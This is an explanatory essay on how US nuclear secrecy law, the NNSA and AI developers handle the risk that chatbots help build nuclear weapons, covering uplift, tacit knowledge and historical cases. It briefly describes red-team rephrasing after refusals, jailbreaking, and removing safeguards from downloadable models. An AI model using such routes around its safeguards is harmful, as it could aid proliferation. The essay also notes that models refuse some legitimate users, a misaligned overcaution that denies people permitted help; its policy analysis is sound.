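# Keeping AI models from helping to build nuclear weapons: the US government's role and the AI developers' role

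## Nuclear weapons knowledge, US secrecy law and the agency in charge

Anyone can ask a chatbot how nuclear weapons work, but US law keeps many of the true answers secret. The company that built the chatbot is therefore badly placed to judge which of its answers are dangerous. Only the government can say, and its knowledge of nuclear weapons is held mainly by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency of the US Department of Energy (DOE). According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in April 2024. They were concerned about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Whether AI should have any part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons is a separate question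 of military command.

### What a weapon programme needs

A state or group that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium able to sustain a chain reaction), a workable design, the engineering to turn the two into a working device, and a way to deliver it to a target.

Specialists usually consider the material the hardest of these to get. Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium occurs in nature in useful amounts, and making either one takes industrial plants that are expensive, slow to build and difficult to hide. A design, by contrast, is information, and the oldest designs date from the 1940s. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts US Cold War production at 1,045 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 103.4 metric tons of plutonium, and cites a government estimate that over 115,000 people worked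 on weapons at 14 facilities by the end of the 1980s. That effort supported an arsenal that peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. A first weapon takes far less material and labour, but the material must still be produced in a plant or stolen.

Much of the NNSA's work against proliferation accordingly concerns material. One programme removes highly enriched uranium and plutonium from civilian use around the world, another guards stocks abroad and looks for smugglers, and a research programme develops ways to detect foreign production. A chatbot cannot supply uranium, but it can supply information, which every part of a weapon programme uses, including the production of material. One point of dispute between those who worry about AI and those who do not is how reassuring the difficulty of getting material should be.

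### The Department of Energy, the NNSA and the weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy's (DOE) responsibility for nuclear warheads goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the act took control of atomic energy from the Army, which had managed the wartime Manhattan Project, and gave it to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's weapons work passed to a short-lived successor in 1974 and to the new DOE in 1977. Congress set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) inside the department in 2000. DOE and the NNSA design, produce and maintain the warheads, while the Department of Defense sets its requirements for them and builds and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them.

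The NNSA has four missions. It maintains the stockpile, works to prevent proliferation, prepares for terrorists or other adversaries who might get hold of a nuclear or radiological device, and provides reactors for the Navy. Its Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which provides security at events such as the 2026 football World Cup, is part of the third mission.

The agency asked Congress for $32.80 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The warhead stockpile would get $27.44 billion, more than eleven times the $2.39 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism together. Within the smaller account, the request raises counterterrorism and incident response by 29 per cent and cuts the nonproliferation programmes by 10 per cent. The agency's stated aims could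 still cover work on AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists among them keeping nuclear "materials or expertise out of the hands of terrorists and adversaries", and a language model might conceivably pass on such expertise.

Most of the people who know how the weapons work are not federal employees. The NNSA has around 2,000 federal staff, a number that Congress limits, while its contractors employ about 60,000 workers, mostly at eight laboratories, plants and sites. Three of the eight are the national security laboratories:

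| Laboratory | Main part in the weapons programme | Staff, fiscal year 2025 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Design of the nuclear part of the warhead; some component production | 12,800 | Triad National Security (Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California) |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Design of the nuclear part of the warhead | 8,600 | Lawrence Livermore National Security (a group that includes Bechtel and the University of California) |
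| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Weapon engineering and the integration of components into a working system | 14,200 | A subsidiary of Honeywell |

Los Alamos and Livermore between them designed the nuclear part of every US nuclear weapon. Plants in Missouri, Texas, Tennessee and South Carolina handle production, and a site in Nevada hosts experiments.

The laboratories also hold test data that no outsider can reconstruct from public sources. The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests before it began its moratorium in 1992. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* describes how laboratory scientists have since used computer models and non-nuclear experiments to assess the weapons, a programme known as stockpile stewardship. A physicist at Los Alamos can therefore check a claim about weapon behaviour against results from real weapons, while even a very good physicist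 at an AI company has to rely on published work, some of which is wrong.

### Restricted Data

Most US government secrets are secret because an official with the proper authority classified them under an executive order, currently number 13526. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate system, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* repeats the statutory definition. It covers all information about designing, building and using nuclear weapons. It also covers producing plutonium and enriched uranium, which the Act calls "special nuclear material", and using these materials to produce energy. Only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category is excluded.

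This definition applies regardless of who produced the data or whether any official has ever seen them. The Department of Energy (DOE) reads the Act this way, treating such information as "born classified" (more commonly, "born secret"), in the words of the National Academies' chapter *A Description of the Current System* (1995). The information is therefore protected from the moment it exists, even if the government had no part in creating it. Other secrets may be declassified automatically over time, but DOE's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) confirms that Restricted Data never are.

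For information from private sources, the rule is a little softer in practice than in theory. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether information that private persons generated without a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. The section that begins *Can information generated by private entities* then requires the department to announce in the Federal Register that it has made a determination, though it need not reveal any details. It is unclear why information that is secret from the moment it is created would need a written determination. Presumably the determination resolves doubtful cases and notifies the owner. Either way, the procedure suits a single article or invention much better than a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

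The definition is also wider than what the government now keeps secret. Over the decades officials have declassified a great deal, largely to allow commercial uses, and the National Academies note that civil power reactors and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel are no longer classified. Weapon design remains secret, as do the production of weapon material, isotope separation, military reactors and parts of fusion research. Congress wanted some balance between secrecy and openness, and the same chapter of the U.S. Code that requires control over Restricted Data also calls for the spread of scientific information about atomic energy to be "permitted and encouraged".

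An AI developer should not have its model refuse every nuclear question, because a student who asks how a power station works should get an answer, as should a journalist who asks about arms control. The subject includes both permitted and secret information, and outsiders cannot fully see where the line between them falls. In 1995 DOE and its contractors had about 5,000 people with authority to classify documents and some 880 detailed guides to help them. They worked from a central Classification Guide, some volumes of which were classified.

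### Who may see it, and the problem of the answer key

Under the U.S. Code, DOE may not give anyone access to Restricted Data until investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the department has found that access will not endanger the common defence and security. (The statute still refers to "the Commission", whose powers the department inherited.) Contractors must agree in writing to deny access to anyone who has not been investigated and approved. A person with a clearance must also need the particular information for their work. In December 2025, Congress added a provision to Title 10, *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, that requires the same investigation for laboratory and plant staff who merely work around a location where Restricted Data are present.

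Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on such data with intent to injure the United States, or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, can go to prison for life. Passing it on with reason to believe it will be used for either purpose is a lesser offence. Both offences apply to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not, including people without a clearance.

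An AI company that wants to test whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon has to ask it probing questions and grade the answers. Grading requires an answer key, and for the most important questions that key consists of Restricted Data, which a company whose staff lack clearances cannot lawfully receive from the government. If the staff write their own key, they may get the answers wrong, which makes the test worthless. But if they get the answers right, then as DOE reads the law they have produced Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer without being able to know it.

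A cleared expert can't avoid the problem by returning only grades, because marking a model's answer "correct" confirms it. DOE has long had this concern about printed sources, and it warned in its 2018 rule that people with access can damage national security by commenting on published material that is, or may be, Restricted Data. A company can therefore learn from a government test only what officials can put in unclassified form. For example, they can provide a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes the detection system that Anthropic developed with the NNSA and the national laboratories.

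Private companies can work with secret nuclear weapons data. Honeywell's subsidiary, for example, runs Sandia, with thousands of staff. To do this work, a company needs a contract or other agreement with the government, cleared employees with a reason to see the data, and premises and computers fit to hold it. A software firm that set out to make a general-purpose chatbot starts with none of these.

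*AI "Born Secret"?*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model which gives instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that there is "a high chance" of liability even if the model pieced the instructions together from public sources. The essay relies on the 1979 lawsuit in which the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The argument fits the broad definition of Restricted Data, but it fits the criminal provision less well, because those offences depend on what a person intends or has reason to believe. A developer that tries in good faith to prevent such answers has a fair defence on both counts. This uncertainty is a reason for a developer to want the government's help.

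### Frontier models, red-teaming and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that its developer trained it on a very large and varied body of text rather than for one task, so the same model can correct an essay, write software and discuss reactor physics. The developer has no list of what the model learned, so people have to question it to find out. Which models count as frontier models changes over time. Anthropic told Axios that it believed the NNSA's work with Claude 3 Sonnet was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, but within a couple of years newer models were far more capable. A reassuring test result therefore applies only to the model that the experts tested, and each new model needs its own test.

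Red-teaming is testing in which experts act as adversaries to find out what harmful help a system would give. A nuclear specialist might pose as someone with bad intentions, ask a question, follow up on the reply, and rephrase when the model declines. The specialist then uses the answer key to judge whether the replies would have been of any use. According to *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024), DOE's budget request for the 2025 fiscal year sought more money for "Red Teaming capabilities" aimed at both open-source and industry AI systems. Red-teaming is better at finding faults than at ruling them out, because when one tester fails to get a dangerous answer, another with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

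Uplift is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability beyond what other available sources would give. If a person's chance of completing a task is *p*₁ with the model and everything else available, and *p*₀ with everything else but no model, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry on fission provides almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming, because the encyclopedia was already available. A chatbot that finds the mistake in someone's calculation might provide a good deal. Uplift also depends on the person, since an explanation that helps a novice may be unnecessary for a trained physicist, who may instead benefit from a hint the novice couldn't use. Uplift is different from secrecy, because a well-organised account of public facts could help a weapon programme more than an isolated classified number. Uplift on one task may not bring a person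 much closer to a weapon, because someone with a better design but no fissile material still cannot build one.

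## Two historical tests of whether weapon knowledge can be contained

The US government has twice found out how much an outsider could learn about nuclear weapons from public sources. In the 1960s, its Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb without access to secrets, and they succeeded. In 1979, DOE went to court to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the explanation came out anyway.

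### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts began to write of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other states would follow. The Livermore laboratory wanted to know how far such a state could get on its own. It tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing of nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

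David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work in the spring of 1964, just after finishing their doctorates at Berkeley and Illinois. Robert Selden, with a doctorate from Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. Most public knowledge of the project comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

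The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, one that would affect a small nation's foreign relations even if it built only a few. They could use anything in the open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but no classified information. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the project's records, explained that managers wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", which could have shown the physicists that an idea was bad.

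Livermore expected the project to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, nearly three years after they started. They worked part-time, for a total of three person-years according to the records, so a government in a hurry might well have needed less time. They had also chosen the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because they found it more appealing, and they admitted that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two critics of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care less about interesting physics and more about quick results.

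Over the following months Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and others. They didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Frank was an experienced designer, but nobody built the device to test his estimate.

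When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory and could use its library, and their report has an appendix on "possible security leak[s]" they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. They considered their own design credible without an explosive test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

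The experiment also left out everything after the design. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants and workshops. An appendix to their report lists plutonium production as the major expense and estimates that the facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s prices, with several hundred staff. So the success shows that a small, highly trained team could reach a workable design from public sources. It is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do, and no evidence of whether the team could have got the material or made the parts. Frank thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, an early version of today's dispute over tacit skill and AI.

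The government released the project's 1967 summary report to the National Security Archive in the 1990s, with large parts blacked out, and the Archive drew public attention to it in 2003. In January 2025 the Archive added a report on the briefings, from which DOE had cut even more. The physicists used only unclassified publications, but DOE still withholds the bibliography, presumably because it would show readers which publications matter.

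The three men needed clearances for the same reason, even though their project used no secrets. Any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down. Livermore could clear them in advance because it had chosen them and knew what they were going to write.

### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland had much less training. He was a freelance writer with an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production, hoping that a better-informed public would press for disarmament. He spent six months reading, touring weapons facilities and interviewing government employees, usually after telling them who he was and what he wanted. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First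 Amendment, he claimed that all the information came from unclassified sources, though someone he interviewed may have accidentally revealed a secret. The article explained the principle on which the hydrogen bomb works but did not give an engineering design like the one Livermore's physicists produced.

In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to DOE and asked it to check the technical accuracy. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued. Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day. On 26 March, after the parties did not take up his offer of mediation, he replaced the order with a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the court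 reached a final decision.

The government argued that the law allowed it to classify information from the public domain if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into a text that would do the country immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. The physicist Hans Bethe supported this claim in an affidavit, stating that the public literature did not reveal the concepts Morland described. The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the data, and that other nations already had it or could get it.

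Warren accepted the government's factual claim, concluding that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He therefore did not have to decide the harder case, in which a text only arranges public statements in a new way, although he leaned towards the government there too. He wrote that even where the information was public, the author had needed skill to tell what was relevant and to ask the right questions.

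Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Such help is now called uplift when it comes from an AI model, and here it meant saving time for a state with its own industry. As evidence, Warren noted that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the United States first exploded one.

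US courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the papers were historical, and because the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment and had no specific statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. He granted the injunction mainly because of what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that a court can later correct a mistake about press freedom but cannot undo a nuclear war.

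That reasoning is hard to limit, because if the feared harm is large enough, even a slight increase in its probability will outweigh any right to publish, and the judge never has to estimate the probability. Warren also relied on written affidavits, so he had to decide between experts without hearing them cross-examined. He acknowledged that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" had reached opposite conclusions from the same material.

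The magazine appealed, and the secret began to come out in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two Livermore reports on the library shelves at Los Alamos that contained detailed information about hydrogen bombs. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. Scientists at another DOE laboratory complained that the government's own affidavits had tacitly confirmed that Morland was right. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had not seen Morland's article, set out his own deductions in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers.

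A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter on 16 September. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department moved a day later to drop its cases against *The Progressive* and Berkeley's student newspaper, which was also under a restraining order. The government considered the matter moot because the information was already public, so the appeals court never decided whether Warren had been right. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, and in 1980 the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute.

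The injunction held back one text for about six months, but it could not restrain a second person who reached similar conclusions independently. A widely available AI model would create that situation many times.

### Secrets compiled from public facts

DOE's current rules allow it to classify a combination of public facts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, two or more unclassified facts can become classified when, "combined in a specific way", they "result in a classified statement". DOE calls this association. It can also classify a compilation, a large number of unclassified items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to deserve protection. Neither rule depends on who combined the information or whether a machine did. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until DOE's director of classification decides otherwise.

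The rules also limit what DOE may classify. Before classifying new information, the director must consider whether it is so widely known that secrecy would make the classification system look foolish, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to produce Restricted Data by repeating an encyclopedia article, but it might do so by drawing a new and correct conclusion from forty articles.

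DOE has seldom classified information that private people developed on their own. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, at first reported that the department had done so only once, for a laser-based uranium enrichment process called SILEX. It issued a correction after the director of classification recalled at least one other case, which also involved laser separation. Both cases concerned industrial technology, so they are weak evidence of how DOE would treat an arrangement of published facts.

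Anyone who generates material that may contain Restricted Data and intends to release it publicly must have DOE review it first. *The Progressive* could submit a draft and wait, but this rule would be nearly impossible for a chatbot to follow because it writes its answers in seconds. The rules also don't make clear whether an answer written for one user is a public release.

The regulations define a "person" to include individuals, corporations and other entities but do not list software, so the possible defendants are the company that runs the model, whoever published it for others to run, and the user who asked. Criminal liability depends on what each of them intended or had reason to believe. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment lets the government suppress information that a private person assembled from public sources. Warren's order was a preliminary ruling by a trial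 court, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerned a human author.

Princeton CITP thinks a developer could well be liable. It reads Warren as having assumed the "reason to believe" element was met once he had found the article dangerous. If a court did the same with an AI company, it might even use the company's published warnings about weapons risks as evidence against the company, which would punish developers for being candid.

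But Warren's findings can be read more narrowly. DOE's general counsel had told the editors by phone, and another official had told them in person, that publishing this particular text would injure the United States. A developer that warns in general terms about future models has not received such a warning about any particular answer. Its position would be weaker if government testers showed it a specific dangerous output and it released the model unchanged.

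The Act penalises a person who "communicates" Restricted Data, and Warren held that the word covers publishing a magazine article. James Goodale disagrees in the New York Law Journal, arguing that national security statutes usually distinguish communicating from publishing. The government tried to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case and lost. Goodale's reading would protect magazines more than AI companies, because an AI model's private reply to one user is communication in the ordinary sense.

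In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects text from a language model as the product of a tool, though not necessarily as the model's own speech. They also regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, but treat the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for it. If courts agreed about model text, the government would face the same presumption against prior restraint that it faced in 1979, and would have more trouble specifying what it wanted to stop. Officials could mark the offending passages in the article before Warren, but a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so an injunction would have to restrict the model itself or order the developer to filter its output.

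Princeton CITP distinguishes models that a company runs on its own computers from models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. The company can filter the first kind, so perhaps only its outputs would be secret. If weapon information can be retrieved from published weights, the weights might be Restricted Data, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies. The claim about weights is the essay's most speculative, because it treats billions of numbers as a document that contains whatever someone can get the model to write. Princeton CITP also questions whether restricting information is the right approach, and suggests that governments might do better to intervene at later steps in building a weapon. Livermore's estimate gives that suggestion some support, since a plutonium plant with hundreds of workers is easier to notice than someone reading about weapons.

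A developer that voluntarily withholds an answer avoids most of these difficulties, because the First Amendment restrains the government. A company can filter its own model without an injunction, but it needs to know which answers to withhold.

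## The argument that AI models raise proliferation risk, and the objections

In November 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the NNSA was testing Claude. Wendin Smith, the agency's deputy under secretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios there was a national security imperative to test whether AI could produce "outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". She didn't claim that any model had yet done so.

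The Department of Energy has since included the concern in its budget requests to Congress. Its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* says that emerging technologies such as AI could improve the country's ability to detect proliferation, but that adversaries could use them to "lower the barriers to proliferation, conceal proliferation efforts, and enable new proliferation pathways". The FY 2027 justification repeats this statement almost word for word. Both requests also list as a priority keeping nuclear experts who can evaluate frontier models "at appropriate classification levels".

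These statements describe possibilities, and officials wrote them to justify spending. The officials gave no example and no estimate of how likely either outcome is. They also referred only to "adversaries", although the same pages describe very different ones: Russia and China, which have large arsenals; Iran, which might build one; and hostile groups that might get hold of nuclear material.

Anthropic has expressed a similar concern, writing in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that as models improve, it must watch whether they give users dangerous technical knowledge. In October 2024, it had said in a passage quoted by Princeton CITP that AI was "substantially closer" to posing real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Because that warning groups these risks together, it is unclear how much of it was about nuclear weapons.

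The reasoning behind all this is seldom spelled out. It seems to need four premises:

1. Lack of expertise holds back some of the states and groups that want a nuclear weapon.
2. AI models can supply some of that expertise, beyond what these users could get elsewhere.
3. Developers can make their models withhold it.
4. A nuclear attack would do so much harm that even a small increase in its probability matters.

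If all four premises are true, developers should find out what their models can do and block the dangerous part, with the government's help. The premise about withholding affects only the remedy. If safeguards fail, AI may still raise the risk, but the developer can't do much about it. If expertise isn't scarce, or models don't supply it, there is no added risk to guard against.

### Whether expertise is the bottleneck

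Gault (2025), in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, reported the view that building a nuclear weapon is a solved problem, and that North Korea built one without a chatbot. This limited point is hard to deny, since nine states now have nuclear weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took nearly the opposite view. They argued, from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers, that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so it can be stored and copied. Tacit knowledge, held by people who have done the work, has not been put into that form and perhaps cannot be. (Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes both definitions.) If all design stopped and the old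 designers taught no successors, the weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented. A later government would have to reinvent them in part, even if it had the old documents.

The two sociologists gave the Manhattan Project as an example in an article for The Independent. The project's physicists at first expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

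Later nuclear weapons programmes could copy earlier work but still progressed slowly. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes several cases. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the Manhattan Project, but still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the project itself. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis found that this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme. Livermore's first two tests failed, although its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Inexperience was only part of the trouble, because they had also insisted on unfamiliar designs. American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into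 a good weapon designer, and at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty such designers.

Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge won't stop a determined state. He called this lack a "show slower" because a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer. North Korea fits his description as well as it fits Gault's. Inspectors were already having trouble with its declarations in the early 1990s, but it didn't test a weapon until 2006. Some of that delay came from an eight-year freeze on the programme, so the case can't show how much came from a lack of skill.

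The objection that building a nuclear weapon is a "solved problem" shows only that a determined government can eventually get one. AI could still raise the risk from states if expertise affects how soon they get a weapon and how much it costs, and the historical record supports that well. Delay is valuable because it leaves time for diplomacy and sanctions. There is less evidence about how much of the delay comes from design, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that a paper design is one of the easier parts.

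A terrorist group, by contrast, usually has no fissile material and no means of making any. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts nuclear threats, which governments can control by controlling the material, with biological ones, where much can be done with ordinary laboratory equipment and modest resources. A group that stole or bought fissile material would still have to do the engineering with few people, little time and nowhere to test. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya, a state with plenty of money, a complete weapons production system, but Dennis doubted that anyone in the country could have used it. Lack of expertise would hold a terrorist group back severely, but only after it had obtained fissile material, which is harder.

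### What a chatbot can supply

If building a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill and judgement, then expertise would seem scarce, but there is also reason to doubt that a chatbot could pass it on. The opposing view is that everything important has been written down, which gives reason to doubt that expertise is scarce. Either view can be used to reject the case for concern about AI, but they can't both be right, because they disagree about whether written information is enough to build a bomb.

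Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI may reduce the need for tacit knowledge, because a language model trained on scientific papers, manuals and simulation data might guide less experienced people through steps that once needed a specialist. This is partly plausible. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, or scattered over so many documents that no newcomer would find it, and a model that answers follow-up questions can help with both. Equipment also replaces some skills over time. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first needed a technician with "golden hands" but is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy. But a model can't practise for its user, and nobody sells a machine that does the hard parts of building a nuclear weapon.

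Experiments in biology give some idea of which tasks models help with. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with either language models or the internet alone. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. For tasks that need only a computer, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. If nuclear work is at all similar, a model would help most with calculation and reading and least in the workshop. The comparison is loose, though, because weapon makers get far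 less chance to practise than biologists do.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that models have much to offer even on paper. Her main objection, as the AI Now Institute summarises it, is that the quality of a language model depends on the data it learned from, so a system that stops Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if that data never contained any. She called Anthropic's promise "security theater".

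A model can't recite a document it has never seen, so a test in which it reveals nothing dangerous doesn't prove that its safeguards work. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have had any dangerous information to give.

The objection rules out risk only if the dangerous knowledge is secret. The physicists at Livermore had no access to secrets, and neither did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. Princeton CITP recounts that the government then classified his work. A model that reasons well from published science might produce such a design without having seen classified material, and DOE's rules on combining public facts allow for that possibility. But the same cases can also be used to argue against the claim of uplift. If a student could design a weapon with a library in 1976, a model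 adds to what a student already has only if it does more, perhaps by working faster or by helping people less able than Phillips. Nobody built his design, so it is also weak evidence of how much work remained.

Khlaaf's other objection is that models make mistakes, while weapon design is a precise science. This was a fair description of the models when she raised it in 2025. Allison and Herzog, who are much more worried than she is, also wrote that the models' expertise was often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. But they noted that this expertise was changing quickly. In 2023 models matched undergraduates on certain standardised tests, and two years later they showed competence in specialised scientific and engineering work that people had thought only experts could do. The results of Zhang and colleagues came later still. The objection has to be checked again against each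 year's models, so a government planning for proliferation over a decade can't rely much on it.

The objection that models are unreliable still holds, but mainly for users who can't spot the errors. A state with trained physicists can check a model's calculations and discard the wrong ones. A novice can't, and may follow a confidently stated mistake for months. An unreliable model therefore helps a state programme somewhat and a small group hardly at all, although the group needs the help more. This difference should shrink as models become more reliable, starting with work whose results the model can check by computer.

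Another objection is that states won't make good use of AI even if it is accurate. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery, who expects governments to struggle to build emerging technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with complicated hardware in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that states will already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's military drone operations grew out of a hobby racing community. This reply is reasonable for software, but it is less convincing for the machinery, institutions and management that held back earlier programmes, because a language model doesn't change those.

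### Whether safeguards can withhold it

If a model does contain useful information, its developer can train it to refuse requests for that information and can filter the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier for this filtering. Users can also try to persuade the model to answer anyway, which is called jailbreaking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 roundtable thought AI was easier to misuse than fissile material and, even with safeguards in place, accessible to a wider variety of people. These experts were giving their opinion. They mostly discussed military command and did not test any safeguards.

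A state that one AI model refuses to help can download another whose weights are public, remove its safeguards and train it further on its own computers, using whatever nuclear documents it has. It may also be able to train a model from scratch. Allison and Herzog want governments to extend export controls to models with public weights for this reason. Until governments do, one company's filter may inconvenience a state programme and perhaps reveal its interest, but it won't do much more.

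Safeguards should work better against a small group, which is more likely to use a commercial service and less likely to have the skill to retrain a model. But this protection depends on the best commercial models being more capable than the best downloadable ones. A commercial model's refusal has little effect once the group can get the same answer from a downloadable model.

Withholding information also has drawbacks. Models will refuse some legitimate users, and developers must work closely with the government to learn what to withhold, which raises Khlaaf's further concern about companies gaining access to nuclear data.

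### A small probability of a very large harm

The last premise resembles Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case and is just as hard to limit. Taken literally, it would justify closing physics departments. The premise should specify roughly how small a probability is in question and what would be lost by eliminating it.

Let *m* be the chance that a state or group gets enough fissile material. Let *q*₀ be its chance of turning that material into a weapon without an AI model, and *q*₁ its chance with one. If the model doesn't affect *m*, it raises the probability of a weapon by *m*(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

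In a hypothetical example, a terrorist group has a one in a thousand chance of getting the material, and AI raises its chance of using it successfully from 10 to 15 per cent. The added probability is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A second example is a state that already has the material (*m* = 1) and whose own physicists give it a 90 per cent chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 91 per cent, the added probability is 0.01, which is 200 times as large, even though the state got far less help from the model.

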